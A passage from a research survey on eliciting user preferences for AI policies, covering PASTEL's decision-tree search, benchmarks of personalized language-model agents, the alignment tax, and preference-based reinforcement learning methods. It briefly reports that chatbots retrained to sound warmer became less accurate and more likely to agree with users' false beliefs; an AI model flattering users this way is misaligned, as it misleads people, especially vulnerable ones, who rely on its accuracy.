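Over-optimisation could explain the difference. If the initial trees hardly differ in some feature, the user's answers give little information about its weight. An error in that weight matters little when the user chooses among those trees, but the search can produce trees with extreme values of the feature, and the error then makes their scores too high. Alternation limits this problem because the highest-scoring trees from the search appear in later questions, where the user can reject them. The experiments do not test this explanation directly. The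 results of asking first also varied much more than the others, with a standard error of 0.047 compared with 0.004 for full PASTEL.

Asking all the questions first can also work well with real people, as it did in the heart transplant study. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* presents separating ends (what people value) from means (the allocation policy) as an advantage. The researchers could ask first because people can compare outcomes before anyone has a policy that achieves them. PASTEL's questions are about actual trees, so they can only be as varied as the trees it has made. Alternation should therefore matter most when users need to see finished policies and the first ones available are poor or too similar.

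### Whether the recommended policies are competent

PASTEL does not require a minimum return. Return is one of a tree's four features, and the other three can compensate for a poor return. How often this happens depends on the users' weights.

Milani and colleagues generated the simulated users by varying the weights in steps of 0.25, with the absolute values adding up to 1. There are 35 ways to divide four quarters among four features, which matches the number of users. If these are the weights they used, 15 users give return no weight, 10 give it a quarter, and the other 10 give it half or more.

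For the first 15 users, alignment does not depend on how well the tree performs its task. Five of them care only about depth and number of leaves. If they want both to be small, their ideal tree has no tests and a single leaf, so it always takes the same action. In CartPole, such a tree would score as fully aligned even though it pushes the cart in one direction until the pole falls over. In PotholeWorld, the fourth feature concerns whether the tree takes a particular action. A one-leaf tree that always takes this action could satisfy all 15 users while driving into every pothole in its lane.

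Some users who care about return could also get a failing policy. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, and a user gives return a weight of 0.25 and shallowness of the tree a weight of 0.75. A one-leaf tree that collects no return is worth 0.75 to her. A tree with perfect return and a depth of four, out of a maximum of ten, is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.70, so she would get the one-leaf tree.

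The Pareto filter doesn't prevent this. No tree can be smaller than a one-leaf tree, so only another one-leaf tree can dominate it, and the best of them always survives. The evolutionary search can also easily create one by replacing a whole tree with a single action. Starting from trees that imitate a trained expert gives PASTEL some competent candidates, but the final recommendation doesn't have to be one of them.

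Milani and colleagues don't report average return, which would show how often the recommended trees failed. They list returns only for the trees in two illustrative examples, one from each environment. An alignment score of 0.977 is therefore evidence that PASTEL gave simulated users trees that matched their preference weights, but it doesn't show whether those trees could drive.

This is a weakness of the experiments more than of alternation. Few real users would be indifferent to whether a policy works, and a designer could discard trees with too low a return before showing them to the user. In the maze experiments of Akrour and colleagues, the simulated expert ranked policies by their progress on the task, so following its preferences produced competent policies. PASTEL lets users care about other things, so it needs a separate check on performance.

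### Assumptions about the user

The noise tests in the PASTEL study are hard to interpret. Milani and colleagues label β = 10 as easy, 30 as medium and 50 as hard, and harder settings are supposed to have noisier answers. But in their formula, a larger β makes the answers more reliable. If two trees differ in utility by 0.1, the user picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 10, 95% at 30 and 99% at 50. Either the labels are reversed or the experiments used β differently from the formula. PASTEL beat both baselines at all three settings, but if the experiments followed the formula, the hardest setting was β = 10, which the main experiments already used.

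Milani and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic users may not reflect the variety of real people. They chose not to involve people at this stage, partly out of concern that user studies overburden participants. It is therefore unknown whether people could reliably answer 40 questions about decision trees.

PASTEL also assumes that its features include everything about a policy that affects the user's choice. Suppose the safety officer prefers one tree because it checks for patients first, and that tree is also smaller. PASTEL would estimate that she prefers small trees and search for more of them. Alternation gives her new trees to compare, but the engineers still have to list the right features, as they do when they prepare a set of policies in advance. PASTEL shows her its estimated weight for each feature, so she might notice the mistake and tell the engineers.

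Another assumption is that utility is linear in these features. The officer may not care about tree size up to fifteen nodes but refuse anything larger. The engineers could handle this with a feature that records whether a tree is within the limit, but only if they know the limit beforehand. Alternation doesn't require linear utility, however. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) learns a non-linear reward from comparisons, along with the outcomes that different policies produce. It compares each new policy with an earlier one whose outcome it has already measured, so each question requires only one new run.

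Finally, PASTEL assumes that preferences stay the same throughout the session, which is a strong assumption for a method that keeps showing people new options. The officer might insist on a tiny tree while every larger tree she has seen is unreliable, then change her mind when a slightly larger one delivers almost everything on time. PASTEL would treat her later answers as evidence about the same fixed weights, so its estimate would reflect the change only gradually.

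## How much performance it costs to respect preferences

The PASTEL experiments did not establish how much return users gave up to get trees that matched their preferences. Other studies measure the effect on performance directly, mostly in agents built on language models. Their results range from a serious loss to a clear gain, partly because performance can fall for different reasons.

### Three sources of loss

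Sometimes no policy is best on both the task and the preference. For example, a user who wants the hospital robot to be quieter than it is under policy A has to accept some late deliveries. Better training can't remove this trade-off, but adding a second lift might.

In other cases, a policy that would serve both the task and the user exists, but training or prompting the system to respect preferences has made it worse at finding that policy or carrying it out.

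The system can also get the user's preferences wrong or never ask about them. It then gives up performance for something she doesn't want, or does the task well but in a way she rejects.

Suppose a nurse weights the robot's two scores equally, so B is the best policy for her. Let P* be the best possible task score and P_B the task score of B. Let P_told be the score the robot reaches when engineers tell it her weights, and P_asked the score it reaches when it has to find them out itself. Then

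P* − P_asked = (P* − P_B) + (P_B − P_told) + (P_told − P_asked)

The brackets contain, in order, the trade-off, the lost skill and the effect of misreading. If the robot reaches 0.90 when told the user's preferences and 0.80 when it has to ask, the total loss is 0.20. The trade-off and lost skill each account for 0.05, and misreading accounts for 0.10.

Misreading a preference can raise the task score. A robot that wrongly assumes the nurse doesn't mind noise would make more deliveries on time, which makes the last bracket negative. To detect this kind of error, researchers also have to measure how well the robot's behavior suits her.

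It is easy to give a system the true preferences and measure its performance, but harder to determine whether a drop in performance reflects a real trade-off or lost skill, because that requires knowing what the best policy could achieve. In a small decision problem, one can compute the Pareto front, which gives the best task performance possible at each level of preference satisfaction. In a larger problem, finding a policy that does better on both measures proves that the loss was avoidable, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it was unavoidable.

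For language models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests ways to check whether training has suppressed a skill or erased it. If careful prompting or a few worked examples restore the skill, it was only suppressed. If the original model succeeds and the retrained one fails completely, the skill is probably gone. The guide offers these rules of thumb as advice.

### Tailoring answers to a user

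Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PREFDISCO*, tested 21 language models on ten sets of questions, ranging from competition mathematics to everyday social situations. They generated 100 simulated users with different personalities and expertise. Each user's preferences, such as for plain language, reassurance or analogies, depended on the question.

Every model worked in three conditions. It answered without any information about the user, after a conversation of up to five turns in which it could ask her questions, or with a full list of her preferences. Language models graded how well each answer fitted each preference, and a weighted sum of the grades gave the overall fit. Li and colleagues then placed the answers that followed a conversation on a scale between the other two conditions:

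100 × (asked − generic) / (told − generic)

If a generic answer has a fit of 3.0 and a fully informed answer has a fit of 4.0, an answer given after asking questions scores 20 if its fit is 3.2 and −20 if its fit is 2.8.

The score was negative for 61 of the 210 combinations of model and question set (29.0%), meaning that attempts at personalization fitted the user worse on average than a generic answer did. However, six of those 61 scores were less than one point below zero. The 29.0% is also a share of combinations, so the share of individual answers that got worse could be quite different.

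Accuracy also fell, from 65.2% for generic answers to 61.8% when the model knew the user's preferences and 60.1% when it had to ask about them. Two thirds of the full drop occurred even when the model knew the preferences, so misreading them can't explain most of it. Accuracy fell 3.5% in mathematics but rose 3.1% in social reasoning. The largest drop was 12.1% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and the largest gain was 5.4% on a test of common sense.

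Li and colleagues conclude that processing preferences inherently lowers performance. That seems too strong, because the correct answer to a mathematics problem is the same for every user, and a model could solve the problem first, then rewrite the solution in plain language. The drop in performance therefore suggests lost skill more than a real trade-off. Preferences about the method may be an exception, since a novice who can't follow calculus may need a solution that is harder to find. Li and colleagues conjecture that training on mathematics rewards a narrow set of solution methods, which leaves models brittle when a user needs another one, but they did not test this.

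The models asked only about one and a half questions on average, and those that asked more tended to fit the user better. But when Li and colleagues made the models ask exactly two, four or eight questions, asking more improved the fit in social reasoning and worsened it in mathematics and science.

PrefDisco tests answers to questions, not long sequences of actions. An agent that acts over many steps can compound an early mistake or notice it and recover, so these percentages may not carry over to policies. The models it tested, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4, are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

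### Doing a task the way its user wants

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the problem of policies. It gives seven recent agents 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. Each request leaves out details that matter to the user, but the agent has a log of 3,051 past events and can ask her questions.

If the user asks for a table at her usual restaurant tomorrow, the agent can find out which restaurant she means from the log. The time and party size aren't recorded anywhere, so the agent has to ask. Where possible, Ning and colleagues chose values for such details that differ from the app's defaults, so the agent is less likely to guess them correctly.

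The best agent, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions but only 47.7% of the tasks the way the user wanted. It was right on 76.3% of the details it could infer and 51.3% of those it needed to ask about.

These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the first is an average over actions, while a task counts as a success only if every action and every detail is right. A typical task has about five such criteria, so an agent that passed each one independently with a probability of 91.6% would complete only about 65% of tasks perfectly. It is fairer to compare the share of actions that Opus 5 got right (91.6%) with the share of all user-dependent details it got right (69.4%).

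Ning and colleagues then gave two other agents a clarification phase, in which each agent looks for gaps in the request and asks about them before starting.

| Agent | Actions completed (%) | Inferable details right (%) | Ask-only details right (%) | Tasks fully right (%) | Questions that were necessary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 39.2 | 60.4 |
| with clarification | 82.0 | 73.9 | 82.0 | 53.8 | 42.5 |
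| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5 | 62.1 | 29.4 | 26.2 | 70.6 |
| with clarification | 76.6 | 66.0 | 65.0 | 35.4 | 60.9 |

With clarification, Sonnet 5 completed more tasks correctly than Opus 5 did without it. Both agents carried out about one percentage point fewer of the required actions with clarification than without it, so there is little sign that personalizing a task conflicts with executing it. Most of the burden falls on the user, whom Sonnet 5 contacted 1.37 times per task, up from 0.24. More than half of the things it asked about were unnecessary.

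The failures show why a reminder to ask helps. One agent that had to book a round trip without being given dates kept the app's pre-filled ones and never treated the dates as the user's decision. In other cases, Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning raised the option of asking, but the model then guessed.

More information about the user helped only partly. With 50 relevant events from the log, Qwen3.8-27B got 63% of the inferable details right, compared with 35% without any history. But with the full log, it asked only 21.2% of the necessary questions, down from 33.6%. Agents were better at noticing visible obstacles, and asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual when the user's preferred option was unavailable.

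All the tasks concern one fictional user, so the results don't show how much difficulty varies between people. Claude Sonnet 5 was one of the agents tested, but it also played the user and judged the results. Human annotators agreed with its judgements on 95.7% of the criteria, which makes serious bias less likely.

### Personality and memory in conversation

A system may draw the wrong conclusion from true information about its user. Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, ran 9,000 conversations in which one language model tried to book a hotel or a restaurant for another, which played a customer with one of ten personality traits. The booking system received either no information about the trait, instructions to adapt to what it observed, or the trait as a label.

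With the label, the share of correct bookings rose from 78.07% to 82.80% for restaurants but fell from 91.53% to 88.87% for hotels. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues suggest that personal taste can play a larger part in choosing a restaurant, while location, star rating and rooms constrain the choice of a hotel. They acknowledge that two domains are too few to test this explanation.

When language models judged satisfaction, the system with the label won 57% of comparisons against the uninformed one and lost 39%. The system that adapted to what it observed did slightly better, winning 60% and losing 35%. Truthfulness, however, fell from 4.71 out of 5 without adaptation to 4.61 with observation and 4.54 with the label. A reassuring manner doesn't require inventing facts about a restaurant, so this drop again looks like lost skill.

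When customers were labelled disagreeable, two of the three models copied their hostility. Across all three models, judges preferred the system without the label by 68% to 32%. The label described the customers' behaviour correctly, but that didn't mean they wanted to be treated the same way. Systems that adapted to the conversation itself mostly avoided this mistake.

Preferences from memory can also interfere with a task. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, simulated 60 users who each worked through 60 sessions of mathematics and programming. Each user had an average of 43 preferences, such as which programming language to use or how many steps of a derivation to show. A session timed out if ten turns passed without a solution.

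| What the agent remembered | Tasks solved (%) | Sessions timed out (%) | Words required of the user (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.3 | 29.2 | 232.9 |
| All extracted preferences | 50.9 | 33.4 | 226.8 |
| Preferences relevant to the request | 52.0 | 44.3 | 188.4 |
| Relevant preferences, weighted for the user | 55.2 | 26.4 | 193.6 |

The last row shows VARS, the method Hao and colleagues propose. It represents each user by a list of numbers and adds a bonus to remembered preferences that match those numbers. After each reply, it looks for words such as "redo" or "thanks" in the user's next message and adjusts the numbers accordingly.

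Without this weighting, the agent had to handle a growing number of loosely relevant preferences, and its answers became hesitant or unfocused. Better selection removed the loss, so respecting preferences did not inherently make these problems harder to solve. VARS mainly reduced effort. It needed less text from the user and timed out less often than a method that wrote itself summaries after each session, but its success rate was not significantly higher. The agent was a small model with 8 billion parameters, and larger models may better handle a prompt with many preferences.

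### The alignment tax

Developers also train models to respect preferences before any particular user interacts with them. Researchers call any loss of ability from this training the alignment tax. In 2022, OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reported that such training made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training reduced these declines.

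According to *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), studies from 2022 and 2023 found that models' confidence became a poorer guide to their accuracy after alignment training. Work from 2024 found that their answers also became less varied, and a 2026 study found that models did better on reasoning benchmarks before this training. The paper attributes the loss of variety to the usual training objective, which can aim at only one kind of answer. If so, a different objective might avoid that loss.

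The standard measure of the alignment tax doesn't separate real trade-offs from lost skill. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) separately measures how often the model gives a higher probability to the answer that people preferred. With both numbers, a developer can see how much alignment improved for each point of ability lost.

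General tests can also miss costs to other preferences. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) examines interventions that push four models towards a chosen value. Interventions with similar gains on that value changed the models' other values in very different ways. A user who asks for one change in a policy may therefore also get several she didn't ask for.

Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) retrained five chatbots to sound warmer and compared each with its original version. The warm versions were up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. The problem was worst when users expressed vulnerability.

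A chatbot can be warm without saying anything false. The instructions for the training material in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) required more empathy and caring language but no changes to the facts, so an answer could be both warm and accurate, at least for the training examples. If a user with a false belief only wants kindness, a chatbot that agrees with her has misinterpreted her preference. If she wants agreement, the chatbot has to choose between satisfying her preference and being accurate, because no answer can both endorse the belief and correct it.

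Training that rewards both the task and the preferences does not have to reduce task performance much. In the PPP study, it lowered the task score by only about half a point.

### When preferences cost nothing

A policy can satisfy user preferences without performing worse when many policies do the task equally well. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 neural networks to imitate the same optimal policy for a simulated taxi that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. A verification program then traced every situation that each network could reach and compared the results.

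It found 82 networks that behaved identically and always finished the five jobs. They differed in how strongly each input influenced their decisions, with some relying more on the fuel level than on the taxi's position and others doing the reverse. This is the Rashomon effect, in which models produce the same outputs but arrive at them differently. An engineer who wants a policy that relies more on the fuel level can choose one of these networks and still have all five jobs finished.

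That choice doesn't affect performance while conditions stay the same, but it can when they change. When Gross and colleagues tested five of the networks on completing seven jobs, the networks' chances of success were 0, 0, 0.18, 0.94 and 1. The original test could not have shown which choice would lower performance later.

Preferences can even improve performance if they contain knowledge about the task. Das, Doppa and colleagues (2018), in *Preference-Guided Planning*, built a planner that breaks a large task into smaller ones. For each way of dividing the task, the planner looks a few steps ahead and estimates the length of the plan and the distance left to the goal. It then adds a bonus for each expert preference for that option and a penalty for each one against it. If the options still look too similar, it queries the expert.

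In 12 planning domains, a planner that requested preferences solved more problems in ten minutes than one without preferences, and its plans were shorter. It also did better than a planner that received all its preferences in advance. Preferences given on request changed the planner's decision in 87% of the cases where they applied, compared with 77% for those given in advance.

These preferences were hints about how to reach the goal, such as avoiding empty pegs in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Das and colleagues acted as the experts themselves and assumed that their advice was close to optimal. Similarly, a nurse who knows which lift is slow could help the hospital robot. But her wish for quiet corridors is not a hint about how to reach the goal, so there is no reason to expect it to make deliveries faster.

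### When the conflict is large

The size of a real trade-off depends on how much the user asks for. Moving from policy A to policy B lowers the robot's punctuality by 0.05 and raises its quiet by 0.50, a loss of 0.1 points of punctuality per point of quiet. Moving from B to D lowers punctuality by 0.55 and raises quiet by 0.40, a loss almost 14 times as large per point. A study that tests only one level of personalization would miss this difference.

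Trade-offs are also larger when the task and the preference need the same scarce resource, such as time. A robot with ten minutes to spare can take a quiet detour and still deliver on time, but the same detour makes its deliveries late on a busy morning.

Performance seems to drop most when a preference changes how the system has to solve the problem, as in mathematics, or when the system is trained toward a style without protecting accuracy. Misreading a preference matters most when the missing details aren't recorded anywhere. In the phone tasks, asking the user for them lowered execution by about one point but raised full success by 9 to 15 points, so the main limit on asking was how many questions the user would tolerate.

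None of these studies of language models worked out the best result that any system could achieve for its users. When a system knows the preferences and still does worse on the task, some of the loss comes from the trade-off itself and some from the system's lack of skill. The measured loss is therefore best read as an upper limit on the trade-off, and better training or prompting may reduce it.

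## Whether candidates must be competent before the user is asked

If better training can avoid part of the performance loss, a designer could train every candidate this way until it does the job well before asking the user anything. The designer could also start asking while the candidates are still weak, as Akrour and colleagues did with robots that learned to cross a maze.

The main reason to put competence first is that people can answer only a few questions. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, note that standard tests with simulated robot arms typically need 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons, which they consider unrealistic with people. Comparing poor policies can waste a user's few questions. Suppose one hospital robot delivers 5% of its loads on time and spends 40% of its travel away from patients' rooms, while another scores 2% and 45%. A user who weights the two scores equally values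 the robots at 0.225 and 0.235. At the error rate assumed earlier (β = 10), she picks the better one 52% of the time, barely above chance. She may also lose patience after watching several such pairs.

However, including a weak candidate can reveal more about a user's preferences than comparing only competent ones. A performance floor of 0.90 leaves only policies A and B. A nurse with a preference weight of 0.3 then picks B 76% of the time, and a nurse with a weight of 0.8 picks it 98% of the time, so one answer hardly tells them apart. If the designer instead asks about B and D, which is late with most of its deliveries, the nurse with a weight of 0.3 picks D 7% of the time and the nurse with a weight of 0.8 picks it 89% of the time, so the answer is far more informative.

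The extra information is useless if the hospital will only choose between A and B, since B suits both nurses better. It becomes useful if the engineers can make new policies, because they then know which nurse would want a quieter robot that still meets the performance floor. Early filtering can also remove the policy a user wants. The same floor excludes C, and the engineers had discarded E before the safety officer asked for a small tree.

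How much candidates' competence matters depends on what the system is learning. If utility is a weighted sum of known properties, as in PASTEL, the user's answer depends only on how the two policies differ in those properties. A pair with task scores of 0.20 and 0.30 is as informative as a pair with 0.80 and 0.90, if their other differences are the same. Many systems instead learn a reward for each situation. For example, if a robot never finds the lift, a nurse can't see how it behaves on her ward, so the system learns little from her answers about the situations a competent robot would meet.

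### Imitating an expert

If the task has a reward of its own, the designer can train an expert on it and derive the candidates from that expert. PASTEL does this with VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. VIPER turns a neural network into a decision tree over several rounds:

1. In the first round, the expert acts, and VIPER records each state it visits and the action it takes there. In later rounds, the latest tree acts as a student, and the expert labels every state the student reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
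2. VIPER adds these labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
3. It draws a training set from the whole collection, favouring states where a mistake would be costly.
4. It fits a new tree to this training set.
5. After the last round, it keeps the tree that performs best in validation.

The student has to act because the expert's runs don't cover the student's mistakes. An expert hospital robot rarely ends up in the basement, so its runs contain few or no examples of getting out. If the student takes the wrong lift and ends up there, the expert can label the correct actions for the basement too.

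The weight of a state s in the third step is

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the expert's expected return from s, and Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a first and then following the expert. The minimum is over all actions, so the weight is the cost of the worst possible mistake. Suppose that the worst turn at a junction costs 0.02 because both corridors lead to the ward, while the worst action at a lift door costs 0.50. Each recorded visit to the lift door is then 25 times as likely to enter the training set.

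DAgger, the older method that VIPER builds on, treats all mistakes as equal. Bastani and colleagues give an example where this fails. One policy copies the expert in every state but one and collects no reward, while another disagrees with the expert almost everywhere and collects nearly the maximum. Counting disagreements favours the first policy, but weighting each disagreement by the reward it loses favours the second.

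VIPER matched the expert's perfect score of 21 in the video game Pong with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. VIPER needed only 127 nodes to score 20 and 31 nodes to score 0 (as many points lost as won).

Varying the depth limit produces a varied starting set because a tighter limit forces the tree to treat more states alike. A tree with a depth of two has at most four leaves, while a tree with a depth of four can have 16. The weighting encourages the tree to group states where mistakes do little harm. Milani and colleagues also keep the trees from every round, and the early ones were trained on less data, so PASTEL's starting set contains weak policies as well as competent ones.

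However, all the trees imitate one expert that did not take the user's preferences into account. For the hospital robot, that expert would be policy A. Its imitators would differ in size and reliability, but none would be trained to avoid patients' rooms. Comparing them could show how much the safety officer cares about small trees, but little about how much a nurse cares about quiet. The engineers could get more variety by imitating several experts, such as the near-optimal policies that DOMiNO produces.

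Imitation can also fail to produce competent trees. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) reports that the trees perform poorly when a tree can't approximate the expert well. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to earn a return of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. A person could hardly check a tree that large by hand. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance, so a small competent tree may exist even if imitation doesn't find it.

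A policy can also have a good average and still fail in some cases. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test runs. A verification program then found that the paddle could oscillate and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one test at the top and proved that the new version never loses.

### Demonstrations and practice without a reward

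Without a task reward, the only expert to imitate is a person who can demonstrate the task. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) began with imitation in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) begins with practice that needs neither rewards nor human feedback. Both methods aim to ensure that people can answer the first comparisons well, as Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

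Demonstrations show the system what the task is, but they also narrow the range of candidates. If the hospital records only one porter, who always takes the main corridor, robots trained to imitate that porter will take it too. A nurse who prefers the back corridor won't see that route in any comparison.

Practice without a reward has the opposite weakness, in that it makes the comparisons more varied but doesn't make any policy fit to deploy. PB² uses such practice as a warm-up, in which a policy earns −log p(s) for reaching state s, where p(s) is how often the system has visited that state. A visit to a lobby where the robot has spent half its time earns 0.69, and a visit to a ward where it has spent 1% of its time earns 4.6. The robot therefore learns to move around and reach unfamiliar places, but it may still deliver nothing, and it may enter the isolation ward because it has rarely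 been there. In the walking tests of Driss and colleagues, the warm-up took only 9,000 of 500,000 training steps.

Developers of language models have also given their models some competence before asking people to compare outputs. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most of the comparisons for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, did not depend on the later stages of training. Many involved text from models that had already learned from examples. A person can usually choose between two passable summaries of an article, but choosing between two strings of random words would teach the model little about good summaries.

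### Asking about what the policy does now

A system that starts asking early must choose which behaviour to ask about. One common rule is to train several reward models and pick the pair of runs on which they disagree most. Hu and colleagues note that such rules often do little better than random questions, as in the PASTEL experiments. They attribute this to query-policy misalignment, in which the questions improve the reward model but not the current policy.

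Suppose the hospital robot is learning to work in the north wing, but its reward models' predictions differ most for the isolation ward, which the robot visited during practice. Asking the user about the ward would improve those predictions, but it would not teach the robot how to pass a bed in the north corridor.

To avoid this problem, QPA (query-policy alignment) asks only about recent behaviour. In most of the tests by Hu and colleagues, it chose random segments from the last ten runs. It also takes half the experience for its policy updates from these runs, so that the policy learns most where the reward model is most accurate. When a program answered the comparisons, QPA learned more from the same number of answers than PEBBLE and a later method, SURF, on all six simulated movement tasks. The choice of questions explains only part of this gain, because the change to the policy updates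 was also essential and QPA reuses each answer on many shorter segments.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether exploration would help by drawing 20% or 50% of the questions from the robot's entire history, and performance fell. This result favours waiting until a policy is competent, since answers about an unskilled policy's behaviour lose their value once it improves. But if the questions cover only current behaviour, they may never reveal that the user would prefer something else.

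### A floor on the learned reward

Driss and colleagues observed this failure in a simulated maze. After four comparisons, both QPA and their own method, PB², had learned a reward that favoured the upper left of the maze, although the best region was elsewhere. QPA kept sending its policy to the upper left and asking about the policy's behaviour there, and it was still stuck after 20 comparisons.

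PB² trains a population of three policies. The first, called the anchor, maximises only the learned reward. Each of the other two maximises

r(s, a) + λ log q(i | s)

where r is the learned reward, λ is a weight, and q(i | s) is the probability that a separate network assigns to policy i when it guesses which policy reached state s. A policy earns more when its behaviour is easy to recognise. The second term applies only while the policy's learned return is at least 90% of the anchor's. If the anchor's return is 10, a policy with a return of 9.3 is under pressure to differ, and one with a return of 8.7 works on the learned reward alone.

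The user compares runs from different policies. After each round of comparisons, the two exploring policies copy the anchor's networks, and PB² suspends the diversity bonus for about 5,000 steps so they can adapt to the new reward. In the maze, one exploring policy had found a better route by the twelfth comparison. Comparing that route with the others corrected the reward model, and by the sixteenth comparison all three policies were heading for the better region.

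The table gives average true returns in the maze and in an open arena. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better. The last column shows a version in which each policy has its own reward model but no diversity bonus.

| Test and number of comparisons | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | No diversity bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 4 | −211.3 | −405.7 | −323.6 | −320.5 |
| Arena, 10 | −126.5 | −112.1 | −164.5 | −115.9 |
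| Maze, 8 | 18.9 | 30.7 | 33.2 | 30.3 |
| Maze, 20 | 146.1 | 110.6 | 98.1 | 107.2 |

PB² was clearly ahead in the arena after four comparisons, but its lead had disappeared by ten. In the maze, it had the lowest average of any method after eight comparisons and the highest after 20. Each average comes from only five training runs, which varied widely. QPA's standard deviation after eight comparisons in the maze was 37, larger than its average, so PB²'s last place there may be due to chance.

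The diversity bonus seems to matter more than the number of policies. On simulated walking and running tasks, the version without the bonus did about as well as QPA. Driss and colleagues suggest that separate reward models trained on the same answers soon become alike. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced RUNE, which rewards exploration where such models disagree. Their growing similarity may also explain why RUNE averaged 90.2 in the maze after 20 comparisons, the lowest of the five methods.

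Variety helped most when the answers were unreliable. In one walking test, the program answered at random whenever the returns of two segments were within 10% of each other. PB² reached a return of about 750, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. With perfect answers, PB² and QPA performed about equally well. No real users took part in these tests.

PB²'s floor does not guarantee competence, because it applies to the learned reward, not the true task. DOMiNO sets a similar floor on a known task reward. Suppose a nurse's first few answers have taught the hospital's system only that she likes quiet. The anchor policy may then leave the robot in its dock, and the other policies can earn the diversity bonus only if they are nearly as quiet. The floor becomes a better test of competence as more answers correct the learned reward. A hospital that records late deliveries could avoid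 the problem by also setting a floor on punctuality.

Like other percentage floors, this one depends on the reward's zero point. If the anchor's return is −10, 90% of it is −9, so under the published rule another policy can differ from the anchor only if it performs better.

### Gathering experience before any preference is known

Zhan and colleagues completely separate exploration from questioning. Their algorithm, REGIME, first explores the environment until it can predict the average features of any policy. It then chooses pairs of policies whose features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered. People compare the runs only after the algorithm has run every pair. REGIME then fits a reward to their answers and computes the best policy for that reward.

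For the hospital robot, we can treat the two scores as features and include the idle robot, with zero on both. The largest difference is between B and the idle robot, (0.95, 0.60), so REGIME would choose this pair first. Next it would choose A and D, whose difference of (0.60, −0.90) is almost at right angles to the first. The user's choice between A and D shows how they trade punctuality against quiet. The first comparison would be unnecessary if we knew that the user liked punctuality and quiet, since any such user prefers B. REGIME includes it because it assumes nothing about what the user wants, not even that late deliveries are bad.

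Its guarantee is that the number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the best return is at most of the order of

κ²d²/ε²

Here d is the number of features, and κ measures how hard it is to infer rewards from comparisons. The expression omits logarithms and factors for the length of a run and the size of the features and weights. Halving ε takes four times as many comparisons. The number of states does not appear, so a larger hospital requires more exploration but not more questions. An earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) needs feedback each time it collects new runs, so its bound on the number of comparisons includes a term that grows with the square of the number of states.

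The hospital could also reuse the runs for every department because they don't depend on anyone's preferences, and many nurses could answer at the same time. But the result is purely theoretical, and it assumes that the designer knows all the relevant features and that the reward is linear in them.

The factor κ also matters in practice because it grows exponentially with the largest total reward a run can earn. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, people choose the better of two runs 99.3% of the time if their utilities differ by 5, and 99.8% of the time if they differ by 6. Telling these two cases apart would take a great many answers. Zhan and colleagues show that comparing single actions can reduce the problem, because κ then depends on how much reward one wrong action can lose, which is often much less than the reward of a whole run.

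Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, find the same exponential growth in earlier methods that collect comparisons while training a language model. This growth is most harmful when preferences are very one-sided, as with questions that have only one correct answer. With their method, the number of comparisons needed grows only polynomially with the scale of the reward.

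This supports removing hopeless candidates before asking the user. If every remaining policy is reasonably good, their utilities are closer together and the user's choices are less predictable, so each answer provides more information. The benefit disappears if the policies are so similar that she can only guess.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) propose a compromise in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm alternates between learning and asking, but collects runs in batches and selects the most informative pairs from each batch. People can answer each batch's questions in parallel, and later batches can still reflect what the system has learned. The method has theoretical guarantees, and in tests it was competitive with learning from the true reward while asking few questions.

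### When to wait and when to ask early

Waiting until candidates are competent before asking the user makes most sense when the designer can measure the task without the user. A hospital can count late deliveries, so it can first train robots to be punctual without asking nurses, then ask them about noise and routes. For the robot swarms that Akrour and colleagues had in mind, the user's comparisons were the main evidence of competence, so the designer had to ask the user before the robots were competent.

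The variety among the competent policies also matters. If ten punctual robots take different routes through the hospital, a nurse can express most of her wishes by comparing them. But if they all use the same corridor, the designer must either lower the competence threshold or use a method that deliberately produces variety. PASTEL lost in PotholeWorld when it used every question on the initial trees, which shows that a set derived from an expert can still have too little variety to be worth asking about.

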